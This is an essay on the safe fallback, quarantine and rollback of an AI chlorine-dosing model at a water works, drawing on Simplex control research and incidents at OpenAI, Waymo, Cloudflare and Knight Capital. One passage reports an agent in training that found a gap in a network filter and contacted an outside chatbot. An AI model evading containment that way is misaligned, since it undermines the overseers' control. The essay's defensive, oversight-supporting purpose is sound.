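Suppose water from the first source uses up at most 0.3 mg/L of chlorine, and a mixture with 60 per cent from the second source uses up at most 0.9 mg/L. The 0.9 mg/L dose that version 14 requested at 3:00 could have left no chlorine in the water, so the module would have rejected it. The flow rule's dose, say 1.5 mg/L, would have left at least 0.6 mg/L, so the module would have accepted it. The stuck instrument wouldn't have affected this check, because the module uses only the second source's share of the flow, which the works was measuring correctly.

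The sum also shows where the present dose limits came from. A minimum of 0.8 mg/L is right for water from the first source, since 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With the second source open, the minimum should be 1.4 mg/L. A single limit for all conditions would have to be 1.4 mg/L, and the town would get more chlorine than it needs whenever the works ran on the cleaner source alone.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, solve a similar problem for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. The researchers calculated the recoverable states for each range of curvature in advance, and the decision module applies only the results for the stretch of path ahead. This gives the complex controller more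 freedom than a single limit for all bends would. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and the design protected it from errors made by a controller trained by imitation. Each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13. The test covered one robot on one task, but it suggests that a plant making a decision every five minutes would have ample computing time.

Estimating the worst case is harder. Yang and colleagues note that these estimates tend to exaggerate how far the plant could move, which causes needless switches to the simple controller. If the works assumed that water from the second source could use up 1.3 mg/L, it would require a dose of 1.8 mg/L and reject even the flow rule.

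### What the simple controller needs

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example of this approach. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary controller can handle. Neither controller uses machine learning, but the works would have the same arrangement, with version 14 as the normal controller and the flow rule as the secondary one.

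A simple controller needs three properties, according to Sha, and the flow rule could lack any of them:

- Protection: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it. If version 14 can write to the file that holds the flow rule's settings, the works doesn't have this.
- Timeliness: it always acts in time. At the works, this means within the five minutes before the next dose is due.
- Fault tolerance: it still works under the faults the company has planned for. The flow rule survived the stuck organic matter instrument because it doesn't use it, but a stuck flow meter would mislead both the rule and version 14.

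The flow meter is a problem for the whole design. Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware and say that Simplex is not meant to tolerate hardware failures. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex to some physical failures by adding a monitor for unexpected behaviour, with its own switching rule, and a more robust simple controller. The works can get part of this protection from its existing triggers, such as disagreement between two estimates, and from a second flow meter.

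### The water already in the tank

By Sha's test, the fallback for version 14 has to include the outlet valve as well as the flow rule. The flow rule can correct water that arrives after the switch, but not water that the pump has already dosed.

Version 14 underdosed the water from 3:00 until the switch at 3:17. At 1,100 cubic metres an hour, this affected about 310 cubic metres, which would reach the outlet between 3:40 and 3:57. The valve takes two minutes to close. If the plant controller checks every five minutes, the latest safe time to start closing it is 40 − 2 − 5 = 33 minutes after the first bad dose, or 3:33. The low-chlorine procedure closes the outlet at 3:25, eight minutes before that.

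By then the analyser will show a healthy 0.7 mg/L, because it measures water five minutes after dosing and the flow rule has been running for eight. An operator who looks only at the screen could reasonably conclude that the trouble is over and want to keep the outlet open. The procedure already requires a hand test before anyone can cancel the closure, but that test could mislead the operator too. At 3:20, the water near the outlet is what the pump dosed at 2:40, before the second source opened, so a sample from there would pass. The bad water is still in the first half of the tank, so the procedure should tell the operator to sample from a tap about a quarter of the way along.

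Once the outlet is closed, water keeps flowing into the tank at about 18 cubic metres a minute. If the works has a drain at the outlet end, the operator can run the water to waste until the bad batch has passed. The batch would pass by 3:57 if the water didn't mix in the tank, but it does, so the operator might keep draining until 4:10 and then test the water. This would waste about 800 cubic metres, and the town would draw the same amount from storage.

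Without a drain, the operator has to stop the inflow and treat the water in the tank. The tank holds about 730 cubic metres, so raising the chlorine concentration by 0.5 mg/L takes about 370 grams of chlorine, some way to mix it in, and another 40 minutes for it to work. The engineer should calculate the dose in advance so that the operator doesn't have to do it at half past three in the morning.

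### Handing over, and not handing back too soon

Switching controllers can disturb a process. A standby controller may start from an old setting, and a valve that moves suddenly can send a pressure surge down a pipe. To avoid starting from an old setting, engineers keep the standby controller running in the background and feed it the plant's actual output, so it starts where the other controller stopped. The flow rule hardly needs this because it depends only on the current flow.

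A gradual handover avoids the sudden movement. The plant uses a weighted average of the two controllers' commands:

dose = (1 − σ) × version 14's dose + σ × flow rule's dose

In the ordinary Simplex design, σ jumps from 0 to 1. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes changing the weights gradually instead. Jäger and colleagues caution that this is harder to prove safe, because the two controllers' commands can cancel each other out. If one would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, the average steers straight into it. At the works, an equal blend of 0.9 and 1.5 mg/L would have given 1.2 mg/L, leaving only 0.4 mg/L that night. The works should switch at once in an emergency and reserve gradual handovers for planned changes.

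Returning control too soon can be worse than a rough handover. Suppose the plant controller returned dosing to version 14 after a single chlorine reading above 0.5 mg/L. The flow rule would produce such a reading within five minutes, and version 14 would then resume underdosing. After three low readings over 15 minutes, the flow rule would take over again. The cycle would repeat every 20 minutes even though every device followed its rule, and version 14 would underdose three-quarters of the water.

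The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means making the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching away. Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha use a pair of adjustable thresholds for this. Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller only when

V(x) ≤ α · c

where V(x) measures how far the robot's position and heading are from ideal, c is the value of V at the edge of the region where a return is safe, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, V has to fall to half its value at the edge. Another common remedy is a minimum time between switches. Jäger and colleagues don't use a fixed waiting time, which they consider too conservative, because they can prove that their robot is stable once it is inside the region.

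Hysteresis alone would not have helped the works that night. A robot that is back on its path is out of immediate danger, but a chlorine reading of 0.7 mg/L shows only that the flow rule is dosing well. The reading gives no information about version 14, however high the engineer sets the threshold for return, so the low-chlorine procedure keeps version 14 off until a manager approves its return.

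An automatic return makes sense when the trigger shows whether the problem has gone. If the plant controller switched to the flow rule because of an unfamiliar combination of inputs, it could switch back once the inputs have looked ordinary for two hours. The works should also limit the number of automatic returns, for example by keeping version 14 off after the second switch in a day.

### Dosing by hand

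If the plant controller fails, or staff suspect that an attacker has changed it, the flow rule can't be used either, and the operator has to run the process by hand. Nobody could set 288 doses a day manually, so the practical method is to fix the pump at a generous dose, perhaps 1.8 mg/L, and test the water regularly.

The engineer can work out how often from the 40 minutes the water takes to reach the outlet. Water reaches the sampling tap five minutes after dosing. In the worst case, it goes bad just after a test, so nobody notices until the next one. If a test takes five minutes and the valve two, then

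5 + interval + 5 + 2 < 40

and the interval has to be under 28 minutes. A test every half hour sounds diligent but would let bad water through. With a test every 20 minutes, the works has eight minutes to spare. Over 72 hours that makes 216 tests and 18 hours of work, or a quarter of one person's time. The lone night operator would have to leave the control room three times an hour, so the works needs a second person on call who knows how to do the test.

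### How many plants could run by hand

The most widely quoted figure on manual operation is that 15 per cent of survey respondents said their organisations could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours. The figure appears in the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report that urges the US government to make resilience a central aim of AI security policy. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that the coalition took the figure from a survey by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training.

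SANS (2026) presented its survey results on 10 November. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said they were partially capable and 40 per cent did not know.

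The figure concerns level 4 in the table, because the question was not about AI. A works that lost only version 14 would still have the plant controller, the flow rule and the operator's screen, so a company that would fail at level 4 might still manage level 3 easily.

Sources disagree about who answered the survey. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals, and Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, calls them IT and security professionals. If Hinton and Muncaster are right, some of the 40 per cent may have colleagues in operations who do know. All the answers are self-estimates, and Hinton notes that the survey had seven vendor sponsors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial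 networks.

SANS contrasts these answers with a separate survey of senior security executives, all of whom expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised their office IT. Thirty-eight per cent expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62 per cent expected to manage for a time on manual controls. The contrast is suggestive at most. The executives were asked about an easier case, since a plant can lose its office network and keep its control system, and SANS doesn't say how many of them responded.

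In its 2023 survey, SANS found that 56 per cent of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The 15 per cent figure from three years later measures something much harder, running fully by hand for more than two days, so the difference doesn't show that readiness collapsed.

The answers about practice are more informative, because respondents are more likely to know whether a plan has been tested than how well it would work. Hinton reports that 29 per cent test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16 per cent have never formally tested them. The executives said that 83 per cent of drill programmes require enterprise IT security staff to take part, but only 58 per cent require plant managers and frontline operators, so in many companies the people who would have to run the plant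 by hand do not have to attend.

In the same survey, 68 per cent of companies also said that losing one or two key people would delay their incident response or put it at severe risk. Muncaster reports that a third are deploying AI or automation to make up for potential staff shortages, which may speed up the displacement of workers that Pendleton and colleagues expect.

### Proving that people can still take over

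Even a well-staffed plant can lose the ability to operate manually. Research on automation in aviation, process control and medicine has linked long reliance on automated decisions to fading skills, and in some cases people who lost the tool performed worse than people who had never had it. There is no comparable sector-wide study of AI in chemical plants, so we can only guess how quickly their operators would lose skill, but we can calculate how little practice they would get. If a plant has to dose by hand twice a year and its ten operators share the work equally, each will do it about once every five years.

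AI already controls some chemical equipment. The Japanese company Yokogawa's system, which learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), ran part of a plant at the chemical company JSR for 35 days, and ENEOS Materials later used such a system for longer. The AI worked through the plant's main control system. Separate safety systems could still shut the equipment down, but they would not have shown whether the staff could keep it running without the AI.

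One proposal would require chemical plants to prove that they could operate for 72 hours without AI, within agreed error limits and under stress. Console operators could switch the AI off without asking anyone when a written trigger occurred, or when its recommendations conflicted with what they could see for themselves. Shift supervisors would decide how long it stayed off. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. The plant would also set a target for regaining control, such as stable operation within 30 minutes, and measure the time taken in drills, the error rate without AI, and the share of staff who had taken part in drills.

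The proposal includes a useful exercise for any plant, which is to list what operators would lose if the AI were unavailable. In most chemical plants, they would keep their control screens, hardwired alarms, diagrams and emergency procedures, but lose suggested settings, forecasts of equipment failure and the software that sorts alarms by importance. Losing the alarm sorting could be the worst of these, because operators would face unsorted alarms when they were busiest.

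There is little evidence for the proposal. Its main example is an imagined exercise on a distillation column, in which the staff expect to regain control within 15 to 30 minutes but take much longer, and a junior operator has learned to run the column without the AI only from training slides. The scenario is plausible, but it is not evidence about real plants. A real 72-hour test would also reduce production and could cause an accident, because it would put the plant's least practised staff in charge of hazardous equipment.

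It is also unclear why chemical plants should come first. Most can shut down safely if their staff can't cope, so for them the 72 hours are largely a test of business continuity, although shutting down and restarting carry dangers too. A water works can't stop for three days, so the case for requiring proof is stronger there. The test would also be easier, because the works could run on the flow rule for three days with version 14 disconnected, at little risk to the public. It could then practise dosing by hand for one shift, in daylight, with the plant controller ready to take over.

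## Quarantining a suspect model

The fallback to the flow rule at 3:17 replaced version 14 and dealt with the water, but the model was still running on its own machine and still had its accounts, its network connection and its place in the retraining schedule. Quarantine has to isolate the model and keep it intact as evidence.

A technician in a hurry may wipe the machine and reinstall the software to be safe. Deleting the model this way would also stop it, but the engineer then couldn't replay the 3:00 dose. If the stuck instrument was to blame, the technician would have destroyed a sound model and left the broken instrument in service.

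Quarantine causes little disruption once the flow rule is controlling the dose, so the works can begin it before anyone knows what is wrong. The works could quarantine version 14 after any three low chlorine readings in a row, and whenever the checksum of the model file changes without a recorded reason.

### Six steps for two systems

The time limits below are placeholders, except for the two minutes, which come from the low-chlorine procedure.

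| Step | Dosing model | Drafting assistant | Finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop its outputs reaching equipment | Plant controller ignores version 14's requests | Staff put aside every draft they have not yet carried out | 2 minutes |
| 2. Revoke credentials and tool permissions | Disable its accounts on the controller and the data archive | Disable the account that reads the manuals and shift log; block the connection to the vendor | 1 hour |
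| 3. Freeze updates and retraining | Cancel scheduled retraining and software updates | Ask the vendor not to change the version | 2 hours |
| 4. Preserve the evidence | Copy the model file, settings, recent inputs and memory | Copy the prompts, retrieved passages and drafts; ask the vendor to keep the weights | 1 day |
| 5. Find everything that used its outputs | Search the inventory and the data archive | Search the assistant's log and the shift log | 2 days |
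| 6. Mark or recheck those outputs | Mark the suspect doses in the archive | Recheck every instruction still in use | 1 week |

Stopping the outputs comes first because they can hurt people. Revoking credentials comes next because a model cut off from the pump may still be able to write to other systems. An agent may also have left behind a persistence mechanism, such as a scheduled task, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to map these in advance. The freeze comes before the copying because an overnight update could overwrite the evidence.

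### Isolating the dosing model

The easiest way to isolate version 14 is to pull the network cable out of its machine and leave the power on, since switching the machine off would erase its memory. A technician should do this, because the operator is busy testing the tank between 3:17 and 3:25. The plant controller is already ignoring version 14 by then, so the technician can take an hour to arrive.

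Pulling the cable can have side effects that the procedure should mention. If the monitor processes only version 14's doses, its signal to the plant controller will stop, and ten minutes later the controller will raise the alarm for a failed monitor. An operator who doesn't expect this could waste time on the alarm. The technician also has to check that the machine doesn't hold anything else the works needs, such as the flow rule's settings.

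An attacker who has copied version 14's password could use it from another machine, so somebody has to disable the account as well. This is harder if version 14 shares an account with the operator's screen, because disabling the account would lock the operator out during an emergency.

Faulty records matter for retraining even if the current model is sound. Because the instrument had stuck, the records from 3:00 to 3:15 pair a low organic matter reading with water that used up a lot of chlorine, and a new model trained on them would learn a false relationship. Four bad records among the 2,016 that the works produces in a week would do little harm, but an instrument that stuck for the whole week could spoil the next version.

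The engineer then copies everything needed for a replay, including the software that prepares the inputs, and records a checksum for each copy. Investigators work from a copy so that the original stays untouched. A digital signature on the model file would also help because, unlike a checksum, it shows who issued the file. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes a paper on signing models and a guide to incident response, which the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, published together.

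### Finding what used the outputs

Version 14 sends its doses only to the plant controller and the data archive, but other systems read the archive. Suppose one forecasts how much chlorine to order, another assembles the training data for version 15, and a third fills in the monthly report to the regulator. The operator also writes unusual doses in the shift log, which the assistant reads. To find all of these, the engineer lists everything that reads version 14's outputs, then everything that reads those systems' outputs, and continues until the list stops growing.

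The engineer also has to decide how far back to look:

outputs to check = outputs per day × days since the model was last known to be good

If the stuck instrument was the only fault, the search goes back to 1:40 and covers 20 doses. Sixteen of these came before the second source opened and were probably right, because the stuck value was typical of the first source. The other four were too low. If the model file has changed and the works last verified its checksum a week ago, the search covers 2,016 doses. Verifying the checksum daily, which takes a computer seconds, would cut that to 288.

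An output should be rechecked if someone can still act on it, and otherwise only marked. The engineer can't change the doses already given, so it's enough to label them in the archive with an instruction to leave them out of the training data. Nobody should delete the dose records, because the regulator may ask for them. The chlorine order is worth recalculating if the lorry hasn't left.

This search depends on an inventory of AI components. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends a complete inventory of the models in use, with each model's owner, data, risks and criticality, and inventories of datasets, model files, prompts and dependencies. Thapa and colleagues recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the parts of an AI system. They define an AI system's supply chain to include data sources, labelling, model weights, retrieved documents,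 software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels.

These lists mostly cover a model's inputs, which helps an engineer look for the cause. A quarantine search also has to trace the model's outputs, so the works' inventory needs a row listing who or what reads each system's outputs.

| Entry | Dosing model | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Process engineer | Operations manager |
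| Identity | Version 14, with checksum | Product version; underlying model and its developer, or "not disclosed" |
| Made from | Training data and its dates, input software, libraries | Manuals, shift log, vendor's hidden instructions, cloud service |
| Accounts and tools | Requests doses; reads and writes to the archive | Reads the manuals and shift log |
| Readers of its outputs | Plant controller, archive, chlorine forecast, training data, regulator's report | Staff, shift log, standing instructions |
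| How updates arrive | A technician installs them | The vendor installs them remotely |
| What replaces it | Flow rule | Printed manuals |

In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) write that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems, but far fewer have decided what to do when one is compromised. The writers are mainly consultants and give no figures, so this is an impression. The inventories are probably also less complete than their owners think, because they leave out the public chatbots that staff use on their own phones.

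### When the model belongs to a vendor

The works can cut off the drafting assistant as quickly as it can cut off version 14, but it can't preserve the assistant's weights, which are on the vendor's computers. It has only the prompts, retrieved passages and drafts that passed through its own network.

Logs can still help staff find the affected drafts. Suppose somebody altered a page of the dosing manual ten days ago and the assistant writes 15 drafts a day. It has written 150 drafts since then, but the log of retrieved passages shows that only six used the altered page. Staff copied two of those six into the shift log. The assistant later read those entries and repeated the wrong figure in three more drafts, so nine drafts need rechecking. If the works restored only the manual, the wrong figure would remain in the shift log and the assistant would keep repeating it.

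Thapa and colleagues describe the same danger in their hypothetical electricity grid, where other tools and automated workflows reuse the assistant's incorrect information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. The works should also quarantine the altered page by removing it from the manual, since other software may read it, and keeping a copy as evidence.

For everything else, the works depends on its contract with the vendor. The figures in these terms are placeholders.

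| Term | What the contract could require | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of faults | The vendor reports a suspected fault or attack to the duty manager within 4 hours | The night shift keeps using an assistant that the vendor already distrusts |
| Version pinning | The works stays on a stated version, gets 30 days' notice of any change, and the vendor stores old versions for 12 months | Nobody can tell which drafts came from the suspect model, and it may no longer exist |
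| Right to disable features | The works may switch off any AI feature at once, without penalty or loss of support for the rest of the product | Switching off the assistant also removes the ordinary document search |
| Evidence on request | The vendor preserves the weights, hidden instructions and logs within 24 hours, and within 10 days supplies the logs and lets an independent examiner test the stored model | The works never learns the cause and can't judge whether a repair worked |

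The independent examiner is a compromise, because few vendors would give a customer their model's weights and a waterworks would have little use for them. The engineer only needs someone trustworthy to run the original prompts and passages through the original model several times, since its answers vary.

A customer who stays on a pinned version also keeps its security flaws. The contract could let the vendor install an urgent security fix immediately, as long as it tells the works and stores the version it replaced.

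A vendor may also be unable to promise all this if it rents its model from a developer and runs it on a third company's cloud. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing the risks of agents, and that no single actor can ensure that an agent is safe. The works should ask which terms the vendor's suppliers have accepted. A utility serving 200,000 people has little bargaining power, so it would probably do better to negotiate jointly with neighbouring utilities.

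Staff who can no longer use the assistant may turn to chatbots on their phones, so the announcement that it is off should include where to find the printed manuals and whom to ask for help.

### When many companies share one model

Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised AI supply chain can create common-mode risk across otherwise unrelated companies. For example, if two neighbouring works each lose their assistant on 1 day in 100 and their faults are independent, both lose it on the same day 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If half the faults come from a model they share, both lose it on 1 day in 200, or nearly twice a year.

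The two works may not know that they share a model, because they could buy assistants from different vendors who both rent it from the same developer. The inventory should therefore name the underlying model as well as the product. Otherwise a works might quarantine one assistant and replace it with another that has the same fault.

Someone outside the utility could also quarantine a shared model. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill introduced in the US Congress in July that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down. If such an order covered the model behind the assistant, every utility that used it would lose it at the same time. This would be a nuisance where the model only drafts text, but the utilities that use it to control equipment would all need their fallbacks at once.

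One advantage of sharing is that the first company to notice a fault can warn the others. Staggered updates make such warnings more useful. If a vendor gives a new version to a tenth of its customers each week, an update whose fault is noticed within days will reach only the first tenth, whereas updating everyone at once would expose all of them before any warning.

### Playbooks that software can read

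The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is the most detailed attempt so far to turn AI incident response into a routine. It divides the work into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and follow-up. Its list of incident types includes drift, which the US agencies' definition of a control incident does not.

Each playbook in the framework should have six parts: an incident description, detection methods, criteria for severity and notification, a containment checklist, detailed recovery steps, and pre-approved message templates. These parts nearly match the six elements of an executable procedure, but they don't include a time limit or a record.

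The coalition also gives an example of how to divide responsibilities for taking a model offline: an AI engineer does the work, an incident commander is accountable for it, the legal department is consulted and the communications team is informed. This is sensible for the later steps of quarantine, but at 3:17 in the morning the plant controller can't wait for the legal department's opinion before taking the first step. The coalition tells readers to adapt the example, and the works should exempt the first step from it.

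The framework's containment advice also needs adapting. One option it gives is to return to the prior model, but at the works that would be version 13, which is unsuitable. The framework is a general guide for security teams, and its six sample playbooks all cover attacks, such as poisoned training data or tampering with the documents an assistant retrieves. A utility would have to write its own playbook for drift.

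The coalition recommends a format called CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) for writing playbooks. CACAO comes from the standards body OASIS, which also hosts the coalition. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that software can read. Each step states who or what carries it out, the instruction, and which step follows if it succeeds or fails. It can also have a time limit, which fills one of the gaps in the framework's list. In plain words, part of a playbook for version 14 might encode this:

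| Step | Who or what acts | Instruction | If done, or yes | If failed, or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network switch | Disconnect version 14's machine within 1 minute | Go to 2 | Tell the technician to pull the cable, then go to 2 |
| 2 | Account server | Disable version 14's accounts | Go to 3 | Call the duty manager, then go to 3 |
| 3 | Technician | Copy the model file and settings | Go to 4 | Leave the machine running and call the process engineer |
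| 4 | Software | Does the file's checksum match the inventory? | Start the search for affected outputs | Call the security lead, then start the search |

The format lets a program check that every step has someone to carry it out and a next step if it fails, details that are easily left out of prose. Companies can also exchange the files, so a trade association could publish one playbook for a common dosing model and each plant could fill in its own names and numbers.

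Software that runs a playbook needs permission to disconnect machines and disable accounts, which makes it a tempting target. An attacker who controlled it could quarantine a healthy model or the plant controller. The works should give the software no access to the controller and leave any step that affects dosing to the controller or a person.

Most of this work is recent. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) calls its incident response system a conceptual framework, and Raunak and Cihon subtitled their May 2026 presentation at NIST "Sketching the Problem Space". For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements to AI security. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third for cost-effectiveness but weren't among the ten most important.

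### How fast and how far companies have withdrawn AI

In November 2026 the AI developer OpenAI stated that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every job in which a model runs for research, including training and evaluation, and model output also stops if the system goes down.

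The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so they don't include the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do. An incident at the same company on 20 September shows how long that can take. Stan reports that an agent in training found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert sounded about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

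The stop came about 162 minutes after the first question. The detector was quick enough, but the company spent nine-tenths of that time on the steps after a person knew about the alert. A halt that took 35 seconds, ordered when that person acknowledged the alert, would have reduced the total to under 16 minutes.

At the waterworks, a 35-second halt would let through at most one more dose. But stopping output is only the first of the six steps, and it doesn't revoke passwords, save evidence or recall questions already sent to a chatbot.

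Waymo's withdrawal from freeways was a partial measure. On 5 November 2026 three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state banned the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The same day, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel.

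Waymo went further than California required, as an operator would if it were tracing every use of a suspect model. If the cars in Phoenix run the same software as those in California, they probably have the same weakness, regardless of where the regulator has authority. The withdrawal is only a partial quarantine, because the suspect software still drives cars in cities.

Waymo's boundary is also debatable, because the cars had trouble with construction zones and police operations, which occur on city streets as well. Restricting the cars by road type is easy to enforce and removes the cases where cars move fastest and road workers are most exposed. The works would make a similar choice if it let version 14 keep dosing water from the first source and barred it only while the second was open. That boundary would also be easy to enforce, but it would be right only if the fault involved the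 second source, and a stuck instrument could give the model false readings with either.

The pause came six days after the construction zone incident. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 over safety problems.

Neither case shows how long it takes to isolate and preserve a model while an essential service runs on something else, which is what a utility would most like to know. OpenAI could leave its jobs stopped, and Waymo's passengers could take a slower road. The grid example from Thapa and colleagues is closer to a utility's situation but hypothetical. Published evidence from utilities is especially lacking on the later steps, such as how many affected outputs a search finds and how often a vendor supplies the evidence it promised. Until utilities publish such figures, the time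 limits in the works' quarantine table are guesses that its staff can improve only by timing themselves.

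## Rolling back and returning to service

By the morning after the underdose, the flow rule has been setting the dose for several hours. Version 14 is still on its machine but disconnected, and the works has stored copies as evidence. The operations manager wants a model to set the dose again because the flow rule works badly when the water changes. Version 13 is still on file, and a technician could have it running by lunchtime.

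That would be a rollback, which is often the right response to a bad update. Whether it is right here depends on what else has to be rolled back with the model, what caused the underdose, and whether version 13 suits the water the works now treats.

### What has to go back together

A model file can't run by itself. Thapa and colleagues include preprocessing code, which turns raw readings into the numbers a model takes as input, among an AI system's dependencies. To return to version 13, the works would have to restore five parts that last worked together.

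| Part | What version 13 needs | If the works forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its own file, with a matching checksum | Version 14 or an altered copy runs under the wrong name |
| Input processing | Two numbers: flow, then organic matter | Version 13 reads the wrong number as organic matter |
| Thresholds | Alarm limits that fit its usual errors | False alarms multiply |
| Software | The libraries it ran on | It fails to load, or its doses differ slightly |
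| Permissions | An account that may request doses and read the archive | It can't connect, or it inherits rights it never needed |

The input processing is the most dangerous part to forget. Suppose version 14's software sends the flow, the second source's share and the organic matter. If a technician restores only the model file, version 13 could read a share of 0.6 as 0.6 mg/L of organic matter. That reading would indicate cleaner water than the first source provides, so version 13 would lower the dose. No error would appear, because 0.6 mg/L is a believable reading.

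Forgetting to restore the old thresholds does less harm but wastes time. Version 14's control chart has limits of ±0.3 mg/L, three standard deviations of that version's prediction error. If version 13's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 mg/L instead of 0.1, the same limits are only two standard deviations, and the chart would give about 13 false alarms a day instead of fewer than one.

A rollback should not restore every setting. If the works has raised the minimum dose to 1.4 mg/L for times when the second source is open since version 13 was in use, restoring a complete backup from that time would bring back the old minimum of 0.8 mg/L. It could also reactivate a password that staff revoked or remove a security fix. The engineer should therefore store the model's settings separately from those that protect the plant, and restore only the model's.

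The works can test a bundle by restoring it on a spare machine, feeding it the recorded inputs from one day when that version controlled dosing, and comparing all 288 doses with the recorded ones. It should do this when it retires a version, because a missing library is not yet an emergency at that point. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend preparing clean recovery baselines before an incident. For the drafting assistant, the bundle would include the manuals it reads and the vendor's hidden instructions, but the works can restore only the manuals.

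### How a rollback made things worse at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release, and an attempted rollback added to the damage. No AI was involved. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

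| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Automatic e-mails begin to report the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff get 97 of them before the market opens and act on none |
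| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the system keeps trading, and remove the new code from the seven good servers |

Removing the new code spread the fault from one server to all eight, although it had seemed sensible because the trouble started just after the code's release. Customers' orders for a new trading programme carried a yes-or-no flag that Knight had reused from Power Peg. A "yes" selected the new programme in the new code but started Power Peg in the old code. Orders with the flag kept arriving after staff removed the new code, so the seven servers that had been working correctly started running Power Peg too.

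The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff could have stopped this by disconnecting it from the market, even without understanding the flag. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed but lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A second technician could have prevented the episode by checking the servers.

Knight had released the code in stages, which is good practice, but the new programme didn't start until 1 August. The servers presumably handled no flagged orders during the rollout, so releasing it in stages could not have exposed the fault.

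### Whether to roll back at all

Before restoring an earlier version, the engineer has to find out whether it is still valid for present conditions. The works can test this from its log, which shows how much chlorine the water used up after each dose. The engineer runs version 13 on last month's inputs and calculates:

chlorine left = dose version 13 would have requested − chlorine the water used up

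Suppose version 13 would have requested a chlorine dose of 0.8 mg/L at 3:00. The water used up 0.8 mg/L, so no chlorine would have been left. This calculation is approximate, because water can use up somewhat more chlorine when the dose is higher, but it is good enough to rule a version out. Here the engineer hardly needs it, because version 13 was not trained on data from the second source.

The engineer also has to find out whether the fault is in the model or its data. If the replay shows that the stuck organic matter instrument caused the underdose, version 13 would probably have underdosed too, because it would have read the same instrument.

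Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a fault of this kind on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a site is a person or a bot. Every few minutes, its network receives a new file listing the features of each request that the model uses. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software failed, and visitors got error pages.

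| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Staff change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors reach customers |
| 11:32 | Staff begin to investigate, three minutes before the incident call |
| 13:05 | Staff move two services to an earlier version of the traffic software, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is to blame |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and finish testing an old one |
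| 14:30 | The old file is in place everywhere, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Staff first suspected an attack. The database was partly updated, so every five minutes it produced either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down.

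The older software used at 13:05 was also affected by the bad data, but it failed differently. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero instead of producing error pages, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real people too. This was still an improvement for two badly affected services. At a water works, a model that kept running on bad data could be more dangerous than one that crashed, because nothing would prompt anyone to look.

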